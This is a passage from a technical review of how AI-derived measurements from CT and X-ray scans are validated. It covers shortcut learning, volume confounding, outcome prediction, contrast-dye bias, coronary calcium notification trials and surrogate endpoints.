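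BHKLab has since turned the shuffling test into software called READII-2-ROQC, which makes shuffled copies of each scan, computes features from the originals and the copies, and compares the results. The user chooses which area to shuffle. Shuffling only the voxels inside the tumour preserves its average brightness, but shuffling the whole scan changes that too, because it mixes in air and bone. *Negative controls reveal volume-driven confounding in radiomics and imaging foundation model features* (2026) extended the test to 3,552 tumour volumes and found the same confounding by volume in features learned by foundation models rather than designed by hand.

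A foundation model can detect a tumour's volume even if every tumour fills the same space in its input. One option in BHKLab's software crops the scan to a cube and resizes it to 50 voxels across. With 1 mm voxels, a 20 mm tumour is stretched 2.5-fold, which blurs it, while a 100 mm tumour is shrunk. The amount of blur can therefore indicate the original size.

Whether volume is a confounder depends on what the number is supposed to measure. Neukirch (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, found that radiomic features typically predicted the stage of a lung tumour best, with a top AUC of 0.722. Staging depends heavily on size, so it is appropriate for a model to predict stage from the tumour's size. A foundation model was best at predicting the tumour's type under the microscope, which size alone does not determine, but its top AUC was only 0.632.

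### Shortcuts in learned models

In shortcut learning, a network relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Badgeley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Their network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When they matched patients with and without fractures on variables such as age and sex, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority, it fell to 0.52, close to chance.

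The network was not given these variables, but other networks in the study could detect them from the X-rays, and identified the scanner model almost perfectly. A doctor who suspects a fracture is likely to request an urgent X-ray, perhaps on a particular machine. The machine then reflects the doctor's suspicion, so a network that recognises it can predict a fracture without finding one in the image. Its predictions would look useful in a study but add little to what the doctor already suspected.

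Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks could identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Body mass index, an obvious possible explanation, predicted race barely better than chance. The networks still succeeded after the researchers had filtered out so much of the image that people could hardly recognise it as an X-ray. Radiologists therefore cannot rule out by looking at the images that a network trained to find a disease uses race, although the study doesn't prove that such a network does.

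Later researchers have tried to make shortcuts visible. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, a program that generates images to show what may be confounding a reading of a chest X-ray. Four radiologists marked the confounders they saw in the generated images and then checked for them on the original X-rays. This kind of check can find a medical device or a hospital's label, but probably not a pattern as subtle as the one that lets AI identify a patient's race. Developers can also look for confounders in the information stored with each scan, and *Detection of Confounders and Potential Confounders in Computed Tomography Lung Datasets* proposes a way to automate this.

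Another approach is to choose harder negative cases. In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models on CT scans of patients with abdominal injuries. The models detected bowel injury as well as specialised models did, without any training for the task. But when the patients without bowel injury had injuries to other organs, such as the liver or spleen, the foundation models' specificity fell by 50 percentage points, compared with 12 for a group of specialised models. That drop means about 50 more false alarms for every 100 such patients. Much of what the foundation models had detected was probably serious injury in general rather than bowel injury specifically.

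A drop in performance on altered scans is weaker evidence of a shortcut. In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2026) ran lung scans through an automated quality-control pipeline before several models assessed them for cancer. Two of the models, including the lung cancer program Sybil, did worse on the processed scans, and Hoq and colleagues conclude that these models rely on context or shortcuts. But the models may have done worse because they were unused to processed scans. Context can also be legitimate evidence for a model that predicts risk, since emphysema elsewhere in the lung makes cancer more likely.

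### Osteoporosis from the surface of the body

At a radiology conference in November 2026, Pyrros and colleagues presented a model that predicts disease from the body's outer shape alone. *Can AI-Enabled Volumetric Tissue Segmentation Be an Alternative to CT Biomarkers* (Hall, 2026) describes how they traced the outline of the skin in 23,479 abdominal CT scans, computed 165 features of its shape, such as the width and circumference of each cross-section, and trained a network on these features. On 24,913 other scans, the network predicted visceral obesity (too much fat around the internal organs) with an AUC of 0.951 and osteoporosis with an AUC of 0.836.

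The obesity result is easy to understand because fat inside the abdomen pushes the skin outward. Vertebral density has no comparable effect on the waist. A collapsed vertebra can change a person's posture, and thin people are at greater risk of osteoporosis, so there may be some direct clues in the skin's shape. But much of the prediction may come from age and sex.

In an earlier study, *AbdCTBench*, some of the same researchers predicted patients' ages from images of the abdominal surface with an average error of 6.2 years, accounting for 76% of the variance in age (Chaudhry, Bedi and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that people with osteoporosis have an average age of 70, with a standard deviation of 11, and that everyone else averages 54, with a standard deviation of 16. Age alone would then predict osteoporosis with an AUC of about 0.80, and an estimate of age from body shape, with the accuracy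 reported in *AbdCTBench*, would give about 0.75. Osteoporosis is also much more common in women, and body shape indicates sex, so a model could come close to an AUC of 0.836 with little information about bone.

To find out how much shape adds, researchers would have to compare a model that uses it with one that uses only the patient's age, sex and weight. Hall reports a similar comparison for fat but not for osteoporosis. Shape did far better than demographic information (95.3% against 25.7% for total fat). RSNA's *AI Tool Extracts Body Composition Data from Routine Chest X-Rays* reports that a model combining the X-ray with age, sex, height and weight estimated body composition better than a model using only the X-ray or only the other four variables. The X-ray must have contained some information that those four variables did not.

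The surface model may still be useful for deciding who should have a bone scan, but it would be a mistake to treat its output as a measurement of bone. If a patient takes a drug that makes her bones denser, her outline and her score will both stay much the same.

The result also affects what an AUC can show about software that does have access to the skeleton. A CT program that detects osteoporosis with an AUC of 0.83 may be measuring bone, but a network can do as well from the skin. The program's developers could test this by erasing the skeleton from the scans and training a second model on what remains. If the second model did as well, the original AUC would be no evidence that the program measures bone. They could also check whether the program can still rank patients by bone density among patients of the same age, sex and build.

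### Reproducing a known trend

Another way to support construct validity is to show that a measurement reproduces what doctors already know. Chaudhari (2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) did this with a network that measured muscle and fat areas on abdominal CT scans from 23,508 people. Among 10,835 people without a cancer diagnosis, muscle area declined with age at the established rate of 5% to 10% per decade, and the ratio of visceral fat to fat under the skin rose in older adults. Chaudhari argues that such matches show routine scans are valid for large studies.

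The match does rule out some serious errors. If muscle area had risen with age, or stayed the same, something would have been badly wrong with the software or the sample. The result is an average over thousands of people, so random errors in individual scans hardly affect it.

However, biased software can easily pass this test. A constant percentage bias doesn't change the percentage lost per decade, and even an error in the slope may go unnoticed. The software that Beaumont and colleagues tested would measure a true fall of 8%, from 130 to 119.6 cm², as 7.3%. The accepted range of 5% to 10% per decade is also wide, since it allows a total loss of anywhere from 19% to 34% over four decades.

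Chaudhari's comparison also tests the software and the sample together. The study cites the match with known trends as evidence both that its patients represent the general population and that its measurements are valid. Both conclusions could be wrong if the errors cancel. Suppose the older patients were sicker than average and had lost 11% of their muscle per decade, while the software understated each loss by a quarter. The measured loss would be about 8% per decade, which looks normal. The study also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so the trend doesn't show that the software can detect muscle loss in one patient.

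The main weakness of checking for an age trend is that it doesn't test whether the program can detect differences between people of the same age. A program that ignored the scan and reported the typical muscle area for the patient's age would reproduce the decline perfectly but be useless to a doctor. Comparison with manual outlines can rule out such an extreme case.

This matters for the study's new finding about back pain. Chaudhari compared 2,622 people with low back pain with 2,577 controls of similar age, sex and body mass index. The two groups did not differ in muscle area adjusted for height. The ratio of muscle to total abdominal fat was significantly lower in the back pain group, but the effect was tiny. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with back pain would have the lower ratio about 54% of the time.

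Groups of this size gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference in muscle area of just 0.08 standard deviations, so the lack of a difference is informative if the software measures each person's muscle. But the imaginary program that uses only the patient's age would also have found no difference, because the groups were matched on age. To support the finding on back pain, researchers would need evidence that the software detects differences in muscle between people of the same age, sex and build, for example by comparing its measurements with grip strength.

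## Validation against later illness and death in opportunistic CT screening

People with little muscle, thin bones or calcified arteries tend to die sooner than others of the same age. If software measures these things correctly, patients with the worst readings should later have more fractures, heart attacks and deaths. Outcome-based validation checks whether they do. It suits measurements that experts cannot make, because a death can be confirmed without reading a scan. A network also cannot score better by copying the habits of the people who drew its training outlines, since those habits do not affect the death records.

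In *Automated CT biomarkers for opportunistic prediction of future cardiovascular events and mortality* (2020), Pickhardt, Graffy and colleagues searched electronic health records for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some. Death from any cause is harder to miss, but it includes accidents and other deaths that no scan could predict.

### Five measurements from one scan

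Programs for opportunistic CT screening mostly measure bone, muscle, fat, the liver and the arteries. They measure bone by averaging the Hounsfield units in the spongy interior of a vertebra. For muscle, they report area or average density, which falls as fat builds up between the fibres. They also compare the fat around the internal organs with the fat under the skin. Fat is much less dense than liver tissue, so a low reading in the liver indicates fatty liver disease. Calcium in the artery walls shows up as bright spots that the software can add up.

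In *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue*, Liu and Ge (2026) consider vertebral fractures and vertebral density the closest of these measurements to established care, because doctors already have a pathway for treating osteoporosis. They distinguish between accurate measurement, prediction, clinical usefulness and proven benefit to patients.

### Discrimination, worked on four patients

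Discrimination is how well a measurement separates patients who have an event early from those who have it later or not at all. The usual statistic is the c-index, the share of comparable pairs ranked correctly. Here are four imaginary patients whose vertebral density software has measured:

| Patient | Density | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95 HU | Hip fracture after 2 years |
| Beth | 130 HU | Hip fracture after 5 years |
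| Carla | 110 HU | No fracture in 8 years |
| Dora | 160 HU | Left the study after 3 years, no fracture |

Four patients make six pairs. Anna had a fracture before Beth did, at a time when Carla and Dora were known to have had none. Anna also had the lowest bone density, so all three of her pairs count as correct. Beth had a fracture and Carla did not, but Beth had the denser bones, so that pair is wrong. Beth and Dora are not comparable, because Dora left before Beth's fracture and may have had one before Beth did. Carla and Dora are not comparable because neither had a known fracture. Three of the four comparable pairs are correct, so the c-index is 3/4, or 0.75.

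Suppose an error adds 10 HU to every measurement, so that Anna has 105, Beth 140, Carla 120 and Dora 170. The order is the same, so the c-index is still 0.75. But if doctors treat everyone below 100 HU, they would have treated Anna, who breaks her hip first, before the error and would treat nobody after it. If Carla's original density had been 140 HU, the c-index would have been a perfect 1 both before and after the error.

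### Calibration and added value

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who have the event. Unlike the c-index, it can reveal a shift in the measurements, but only if researchers fitted the prediction model before the shift occurred. Suppose a model lowers the predicted risk of death by 1.2% for each additional Hounsfield unit (HU) of bone density. If a new scanner setting adds 15.7 HU to every patient's measurement, predicted risks fall by about 17%, so the model predicts a 5% risk for a group whose true risk is 6%. A hospital that follows enough patients will see more deaths than the model predicted.

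If the hospital then refits the model on its own patients, the new model compensates for the error, and 6% of patients with a predicted risk of 6% die, even though the density measurements are as wrong as before. Good calibration therefore shows that the predicted risks are right for that hospital, but not that the density measurements are accurate.

A scan's added value is how much it improves prediction beyond what doctors already know. The fair test compares a model that uses age, sex and the usual risk factors with one that also uses the scan.

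### Contrast dye and the treatment threshold

Contrast agent raises the bone density that software measures on a CT scan. The agent contains iodine, which absorbs X-rays strongly, and blood carries some of it into the marrow between the struts of spongy bone. *Opportunistic osteoporosis assessment from routine CT* (Gotta, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studied 597 patients in Frankfurt who each had three scans in one session: one without contrast agent, one as the agent reached the arteries and one somewhat later, in the venous phase. The median density of the first lumbar vertebra was about 128 HU without contrast agent. It rose by 23.6 HU in the arterial phase and by 15.7 HU in the venous phase.

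On the scans without dye, 210 patients had osteoporosis by the study's CT criteria. Of these, 72 fell into the milder category, osteopenia, in the arterial phase and 80 in the venous phase. More than a third of these patients could therefore lose the diagnosis because of the dye, although their bones had not changed in the minutes between scans.

Gotta and colleagues also report that the diagnosis changed in over half of all patients, which overstates the effect. They added the 29.3% whose diagnosis changed in the arterial phase to the 22.5% whose diagnosis changed in the venous phase. This counts patients twice if their diagnosis changed in both phases, so the true share could be as low as 29.3%.

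Larger studies have found smaller effects. Gotta and colleagues cite work in which dye raised vertebral density by about 11 HU on average and CT remained about as accurate at identifying osteoporosis. They attribute the difference from their own results to averaging in large groups, but averaging cannot remove an error that goes in the same direction for nearly everyone. More likely, this kind of error barely changes measures of discrimination. Suppose vertebral density has a standard deviation of 42 HU and predicts death with a c-index of 0.637. If half of the patients, chosen at random, received dye that added 15.7 HU, the c-index would fall only to about 0.635.

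Hospitals could use a separate threshold for scans with dye, but the right correction is uncertain. *The impact of iodinated contrast medium on bone mineral density (BMD) quantification* found an average rise of 28.8 points in the venous phase and recommends always measuring in the same phase. It also cites proposed cut-offs for osteoporosis of 89.7 HU without dye and 96.7 HU shortly after the injection. The 7 HU difference is less than a third of the rise in the Frankfurt patients in the arterial phase. The amount of dye in the marrow depends on the dose and the time between injection and scan, so a correction from one hospital may not suit another.

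### Five measurements in 9,223 adults

Pickhardt and colleagues ran automated tools on abdominal scans of 9,223 adults without symptoms, who had come to a hospital in Wisconsin between 2004 and 2016 for colon cancer screening. They had developed the tools on other patients and did not adjust them for this group. Over a median of 8.8 years, 549 people died. The c-indices for death were:

| Predictor | C-index |
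|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.520 |
| Liver density | 0.602 |
| Vertebral density | 0.637 |
| Ratio of visceral fat to fat under the skin | 0.648 |
| Framingham risk score | 0.681 |
| Muscle density | 0.700 |
| Calcium in the aorta | 0.735 |
| Calcium, muscle, liver and fat ratio together | 0.780 |
| The same four plus the Framingham score | 0.778 |

The Framingham score combines age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking to predict cardiovascular disease. The amount of calcium in the aorta was a better predictor, even without any information from the patient's records.

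Age alone would have predicted death about as well as the Framingham score. Adults' risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age, and the ages in this group had a standard deviation of 7.8 years. If the ages were normally distributed, age would give a c-index of about 0.68. Muscle density, with a c-index of 0.700, was therefore probably not much better than age at predicting death.

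Pickhardt and colleagues report that adding age and sex to the CT measurements improved prediction only slightly. This shows that the scans already contained most of the predictive information in age, as one would expect because arteries calcify over decades. Adding the four CT measurements to the Framingham score, which includes age, tests what the scans contribute beyond age. This raised the c-index from 0.681 to 0.778, a large gain that age cannot easily explain. The comparison still favors CT, because the Framingham score was not designed to predict deaths from cancer or other causes. The CT measurements might have improved prediction less if they had been added to a model that used the same clinical information to predict all deaths.

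Even a good c-index leaves a lot of uncertainty about individuals. The quarter of patients with the most calcium died at 4.53 times the rate of the rest. Given 549 deaths in all, roughly 14% of the top quarter died, compared with 3% of everyone else, and about 40% of the deaths occurred outside the top quarter.

Pickhardt and colleagues illustrate the method with a 52-year-old man whose Framingham score put him at low risk (5%). Their model used his scan to predict a 40% risk of a cardiovascular event within five years, and he had a heart attack after three. One patient's outcome cannot show whether the 40% figure was accurate. Neither can the study's c-indices and hazard ratios (ratios of event rates), which depend only on how patients compare with one another.

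### Body composition in the National Lung Screening Trial

The National Lung Screening Trial gave CT scans to American smokers and former smokers at high risk of lung cancer. Xu, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Body Composition in Lung Cancer Screening*, measured muscle and fat under the skin on the first scans of 20,768 participants. They compared models with and without these measurements. Both versions included age, body mass index, emphysema, coronary calcium, earlier illnesses and the other factors in a standard lung cancer risk model. This made the comparison a much harder test of added value than one with the Framingham score.

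Adding the measurements improved the prediction of death from any cause, from cardiovascular disease and from lung cancer, as judged by a likelihood ratio test. This test compares how probable the observed deaths are under the models with and without the measurements. For cardiovascular deaths among men, the test statistic was 69.94 (p < 0.001).

In a large study, a small improvement can produce a statistic of that size, because the statistic grows with the number of deaths. RSNA's *AI Uses Lung CT Data to Predict Mortality Risk* (2023) reports that 680 men died of cardiovascular disease. If the event is uncommon and the log-risk scores are normally distributed, dividing the statistic by the number of deaths gives the increase in the variance of the scores, which here is 0.10. If the clinical factors alone had a c-index of 0.70, this increase would raise it to just under 0.72. The body composition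 measurements almost certainly contain information that the clinical factors lack, but adding them to the model would put only one or two more pairs of men in every hundred in the right order.

The effects look much bigger before adjustment. RSNA gives a hazard ratio of 2.27 for cardiovascular death among men with low muscle density, compared with men in the middle of the range. This figure is not adjusted for the older age and poorer health of men with fatty muscle. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study AI assessment of chest CT may predict multiple mortality risks* repeats the more than twofold risk and also reports a 22% fall in lung cancer deaths among men for each additional 7.6 HU of muscle density.

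Men with low muscle density developed lung cancer more often, but once Xu and colleagues adjusted for smoking, emphysema and the other factors, body composition no longer improved the prediction significantly. The simplest explanation is that heavy smokers have both fattier muscle and more cancer. The adjusted results for deaths are harder to explain this way, because those models included the same factors.

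A newer study used MRI, which avoids radiation and the problem of dye in the bones. It followed the 66,608 British and German volunteers whose fat and muscle scores serve as a reference for other patients. HospiMedica's *AI Body Composition MRI Analysis Predicts Cardiometabolic Disease Risk* (2026) reports that people with high visceral fat had 2.26 times the risk of later diabetes, and those with high fat within the muscles had 1.54 times the risk of major cardiovascular events. People with little muscle had 1.44 times the risk of death after accounting for their cardiometabolic risk factors.

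The pattern across outcomes is useful evidence that the software measures visceral fat. Visceral fat is known to affect how the body handles sugar, so the association with diabetes makes sense. If a program's fat reading had predicted only accidental deaths, one would suspect that it was measuring something else. But these results are relative risks, which don't measure how many more patients the software would rank correctly.

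### Calcium scores in Veterans Affairs hospitals

Calcium in the coronary arteries has one of the longest records of predicting heart attacks. The standard measure is the Agatston score. To calculate it, software finds spots brighter than 130 HU in the artery walls and multiplies the area of each by a weight from 1 to 4, depending on its brightest point. A spot of 10 mm² that peaks at 250 HU has a weight of 2 and adds 20 to the score. If the heart's motion blurs the spot so that it peaks at 190 HU, the weight drops to 1 and the spot adds only 10, unless blurring also spreads it over a larger area. Dedicated calcium scans therefore time the exposure to the heartbeat, a technique called gating that ordinary chest scans do not use.

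*Deep convolutional neural networks to predict cardiovascular risk from computed tomography* tested automatic calcium scoring on both kinds of scan in 20,084 people. After adjustment for other risk factors, those with high scores had up to 4.3 times the rate of cardiovascular events.

Hagopian, Strebel and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunistic Coronary Calcium Screening in the Veterans Affairs National Healthcare*, developed a program for ordinary chest scans from 98 medical centres that treat American military veterans. In 795 patients who also had a gated scan within a year, they could compare the program with the standard method and with later deaths. Agreement across four categories of calcium was good but far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The deaths over ten years were:

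| Calcium score | Deaths, by AI on the ordinary scan | Deaths, by the gated scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Over 400 | 60.2% | 53.4% |
| Hazard ratio | 3.49 | 3.17 |

The hazard ratio cannot settle whether the AI score or the gated scan score is closer to the true amount of calcium. Later deaths favor the AI, but it worked from blurrier images, so it is hard to believe that it measured calcium better. The table suggests that the program may instead read too low. It would then give a score of 0 to some people who have a little calcium, and a score over 400 only to those with a great deal. Both groups would have higher death rates than the corresponding groups on the gated scan, as they do here. The differences could also be due to chance, since there were only 795 patients across four categories.

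The same data show why risk estimates do not transfer between populations. A quarter of the veterans without detectable coronary calcium died within ten years. In the Wisconsin study, only 6% of all participants, including those with badly calcified aortas, died over a median of 8.8 years. A program trained on the veterans' data would greatly overestimate risk for healthy people at a screening clinic, even if it ranked them perfectly from lowest to highest risk. Women made up only 5.9% of patients in the training data, and Mass General Brigham's *AI detects hidden heart disease* lists the exclusively veteran population as a limitation.

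Hagopian and colleagues then ran the program on 8,052 recent lung screening scans. Within 11 months, 2.7% of patients with scores over 400 had died, compared with 0.8% of those with a score of 0. The ratio was similar at hospitals that had contributed no training data. But about 1,670 patients had a score of 0, so the 0.8% represents only about 13 deaths.

### Scores that no reader could assign

A cardiologist with enough time could outline every spot of calcium by hand. Other programs produce scores that have no manual equivalent, and the main evidence for these scores is often how well they predict later illness and death.

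One such score is meant to measure inflammation in the coronary arteries. An inflamed artery releases substances that stop nearby fat cells from storing fat, so the fat around it becomes more watery and its density rises by a few Hounsfield units. Radiologists cannot see a difference that small across a thin layer of tissue. The ORFAN study, published in 2024, followed British patients after coronary CT scans and found that a score based on this fat predicted deaths from heart disease, even in patients whose arteries were not badly narrowed.

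ORFAN's result is stronger evidence that the score predicts outcomes than that it measures inflammation. The fat's measured density also depends on the X-ray tube's voltage, and voxels at the edge of an artery mix fat with bright, dye-filled blood. Fat that surgeons remove during heart operations provides better evidence about inflammation, because a laboratory can test it directly. The score's developers had made comparisons with such samples in earlier work, so they did not have to rely on deaths to show what the score measured.

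*Explainable Cross-Disease Reasoning for Cardiovascular Risk Assessment from Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2025) describes how Sybil, a neural network for lung screening, predicts the risk of lung cancer over one to six years from a scan, and reports that it also performs well on patients from other hospitals. Sybil's output is a prediction rather than a measurement of something in the body. A radiologist can check much of the one-year prediction by looking for a nodule, because a cancer diagnosed within a year is often already visible on the scan. This check is less useful for the six-year prediction, since a cancer that appears after five years may have left no visible trace on the scan.

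The outcome also depends partly on radiologists. A patient is diagnosed with lung cancer after a radiologist notices something suspicious and a doctor orders a biopsy. If the radiologist misses a slow-growing tumour, the patient counts as free of cancer for that year, and a network's correct detection of the tumour counts as a false positive. A network that misses the same tumours as radiologists therefore scores too high over the first year or two. Longer follow-up corrects most of this, because few lung cancers stay undetected for six years.

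Some risk scores have parts that a person can inspect. *Opportunistic Assessment Of Cardiovascular Risk Using Ai-Derived Structural Aortic And Cardiac* (2025) describes a model that uses the size and shape of the heart on a chest CT scan. Among the best predictors were the volume of the left ventricle for heart attack and the roundness of the left atrium for stroke. The model had predictive value beyond that of the usual clinical calculators. A radiologist can see whether the software has outlined the atrium correctly, although nobody can check the final risk by eye.

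At the other extreme, Percival, a model from the University of Pennsylvania, learns general patterns from scans together with laboratory results and medical histories. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) reports that researchers trained it on about 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients, and that it found signs of irregular heartbeat and chronic kidney disease. It also identified pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and pneumonia more reliably than TotalSegmentator, but this is a weak test because TotalSegmentator was not designed to diagnose disease.

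The kidney result needs a control for contrast dye. Doctors often avoid giving dye to patients with poor kidney function, so a network could predict kidney disease partly from the absence of dye rather than from the kidneys themselves. Testing Percival only on scans without dye would show how much it depends on this. The training data also contain an average of eight scans per patient, far more than most people ever have, so the model has learned mostly from people who were already seriously ill or closely monitored. Penn Medicine says the model is still in preclinical testing.

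### From predicting death to measuring muscle

A reading can predict early death without measuring muscle, because many other things go with an early death. Grey hair is one of them, so a program that counted grey hairs would also predict it. Yet researchers often treat prediction as proof of measurement, reasoning that because people with little muscle die sooner and people with low readings also die sooner, low readings must mean little muscle.

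Xu and colleagues adjusted for age and much else, but undiagnosed illness is harder to adjust for. A cancer can waste a patient's muscle months before it kills, and if it is undiagnosed, no list of earlier diagnoses will include it. Researchers can remove many such cases by leaving out deaths in the first year or two. Defenders of the software can also reasonably reply that these patients really do have low muscle, so the software has measured it correctly. The hidden cancer casts doubt on the idea that more muscle would have saved the patient, but not on the measurement.

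Selection is a more serious problem for opportunistic screening, which is supposed to work on whatever scans a hospital has. Pickhardt and colleagues' participants were generally healthy and about 90% white, and all of their scans came from one manufacturer's machines at one voltage, without contrast dye. These conditions are close to ideal. Pickhardt and colleagues called for tests in other populations and were already testing the tools on scans with dye. In the lung screening study, RSNA reports that 4,371 of about 25,100 participants were excluded from the analysis, more than half of them because their scans lacked the right kind of image reconstruction. The results do not show how well the software would work on those scans.

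Because hospitals store old scans, researchers can study long-term outcomes without waiting years for them. They can run this year's software on a scan from 2010 and look up the same day whether the patient is still alive. The drawback is that the scan came from a 2010 scanner, and the patient received the treatments of that time. In Hagopian and colleagues' two tests, the ten-year results came from scans made before 2020, while the recent scans had only 11 months of follow-up.

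Treatment can make a good measurement look worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with a lot of calcium would have a heart attack without treatment, compared with 100 of 1,000 with little. If doctors treat the first group and prevent 30% of its heart attacks, 140 remain, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4 even though the calcium score is just as accurate. This was an issue among the veterans, since about 70% of the surviving lung screening patients with scores over 400 had prescriptions for cholesterol-lowering drugs. Statins, the most common of these drugs, can even increase the calcium in plaques while making a heart attack less likely, so a patient's score can correctly rise as the risk falls.

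Hagopian and colleagues found that 2.5% of high-scoring patients who had ever received such drugs died, compared with 4.5% of those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is biased in favour of the drugs because patients who died early had less time to get a prescription. Only a trial can show whether treating people based on their score saves lives.

Validating a score against outcomes is enough as long as the software presents its output as a risk and the scanners and patients stay like those in the study. The best argument for this is that a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk, so if a score predicts heart attacks better than the alternatives, it hardly matters whether it measures calcium or something correlated with calcium. But a doctor who uses the same number to track a patient's muscle during an exercise programme, or to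 compare bone density with a treatment threshold, also needs evidence that it measures muscle or bone density correctly.

Pickhardt and colleagues also reply that people can inspect what their tools have outlined, unlike the output of a black box. A correct outline and good prediction together rule out most of the alternatives, including the grey hairs, but not the effect of dye. In the Frankfurt study, two radiologists confirmed that the software had found the right part of every vertebra. The dye would have changed the ranking of patients little, but with it more than a third of those with osteoporosis no longer met the criteria for the diagnosis. The error was detectable only because each patient also had a scan without dye.

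## Whether acting on the measurement helps patients

A doctor who acts on a number from a scan may be relying on three claims: that the number is accurate, that it predicts harm, and that using it reduces harm. The third doesn't follow from the other two. For example, software that estimated a patient's age from a CT scan could be accurate to within a year and would predict death well, but doctors can't change a patient's age.

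CaRi-Heart is a commercial program that uses the fat around the coronary arteries to score inflammation, the approach that the ORFAN study linked to deaths from heart disease. In 2023, NICE, which advises the NHS in England on which treatments and devices to use, restricted the program to research until someone had identified treatments to reduce coronary inflammation and cardiac death. A high score might well mean a high risk, but it was unclear what a doctor should do about it.

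### Telling doctors about coronary calcium

Calcium in the coronary arteries is easier to act on, because doctors can prescribe statins, which lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. In the NOTIFY-1 project, Stanford researchers ran a program that detects this calcium on 2014 to 2019 chest scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The program found calcium in 424 of 2,113 patients with no known artery disease and no previous statin prescription. After further exclusions, the researchers randomly assigned 194 patients to notification or usual care, and a radiologist confirmed calcium in 173. Notified patients and their primary care doctors received an image of the calcium and the guideline advice on statins. Within six months, 44 of 86 notified patients (51.2%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 of 87 (6.9%) under usual care.

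The larger *AI INFORM Trial* (Huck, Blair and colleagues, 2026) had similar results. It randomised 660 patients at one Boston centre and notified only the doctors, by email and through the electronic record. After a year, 62.7% of the notification group had started or stepped up cholesterol treatment, compared with 19.1% of the usual-care group. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notification group and 4 mg/dL in the usual-care group. The investigator Ron Blankstein interprets the drop as a sign that patients were taking the drugs, which prescription counts alone cannot show (Hall, 2026, *SCCT*).

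The trial also recorded nine deaths in the notification group and two in the usual-care group (p = 0.035), a difference that Huck and colleagues leave out of their poster's conclusions. Only four of the nine and one of the two were cardiovascular, and a year of cholesterol treatment is unlikely to have caused the others. Huck and colleagues made eleven comparisons that did not involve cholesterol. If these were independent and notification affected none of them, at least one would have a p-value this low up to a third of the time. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation, but the trial offers no evidence that notification saves lives. Nanox.AI, which makes the software, helped fund the trial.

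Another trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, tested notification in real time. The American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026) discusses the trial's results on statin prescriptions, which were published in November 2025. According to the review *Coronary artery calcium score*, the trial is also designed to track cardiovascular events over ten years, so those results are years away.

### Counting heart attacks and deaths

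No published trial has shown that finding calcium with AI on an existing scan prevents heart attacks or deaths. The most direct test would have been NOTIFY, a trial of 40,000 people with calcium scores above 100 on lung screening scans. Its main outcome was death, heart attack or stroke over six years. One copy of its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)*, lists the trial as about to start enrolling, but another copy, updated in February 2026, lists it as withdrawn (Syfrah, 2023).

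The trial had to be large because the expected benefit is small. Statin trials suggest that lowering LDL by 39 mg/dL cuts major cardiovascular events by about 22%. At that rate, the 13 mg/dL gap between the groups in AI INFORM would cut events by about 8%. If 10% of the usual-care group had an event during the trial, researchers would need about 43,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

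Trials of dedicated calcium scans have counted events such as heart attacks, with disappointing results. CorCal Outcomes randomised 5,772 Americans to statin advice based on either a calcium scan or a standard risk calculator (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). After 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to reopen an artery. The hazard ratio was 0.99, but its confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 1.38, so advice based on the scan could have been considerably better or worse.

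The calculator recommended statins more than three times as often as the scan did, but only 23% of the people it selected kept taking them, compared with 62% of those selected by the scan. Similar numbers of people in the two groups therefore probably followed advice to take a statin. This suggests that patients are more persuaded by a picture of calcium than by a calculated risk, but it does not show that the scan identified the right patients.

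In Denmark, the DANCAVAS trial invited 16,736 men aged 65 to 74 to heart screening that included a calcium scan, and did not invite another 29,790. AuntMinnie's *Cardiac screening including CT may not reduce mortality* reports no significant reduction in deaths. A second trial, in 31,268 men, found the same. The European Society of Cardiology says the researchers compared the uninvited men with everyone they had invited, including those who never came. This avoids comparing health-conscious volunteers with everybody else, but it dilutes any benefit to the men who attended. The screening also included blood tests and blood pressure measurements, so even a clear benefit would not have shown what the calcium scan contributed.

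In *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies. Most were retrospective and from a single centre, and the reviewers judged them mainly by the area under the curve. Such studies can show that software identifies people with weak bones, but not that identifying them reduces fractures.

### When a measurement can stand in for health

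Estimating an 8% benefit from a fall in cholesterol treats cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate, which researchers usually state as four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
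4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

Writing T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the fourth criterion is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

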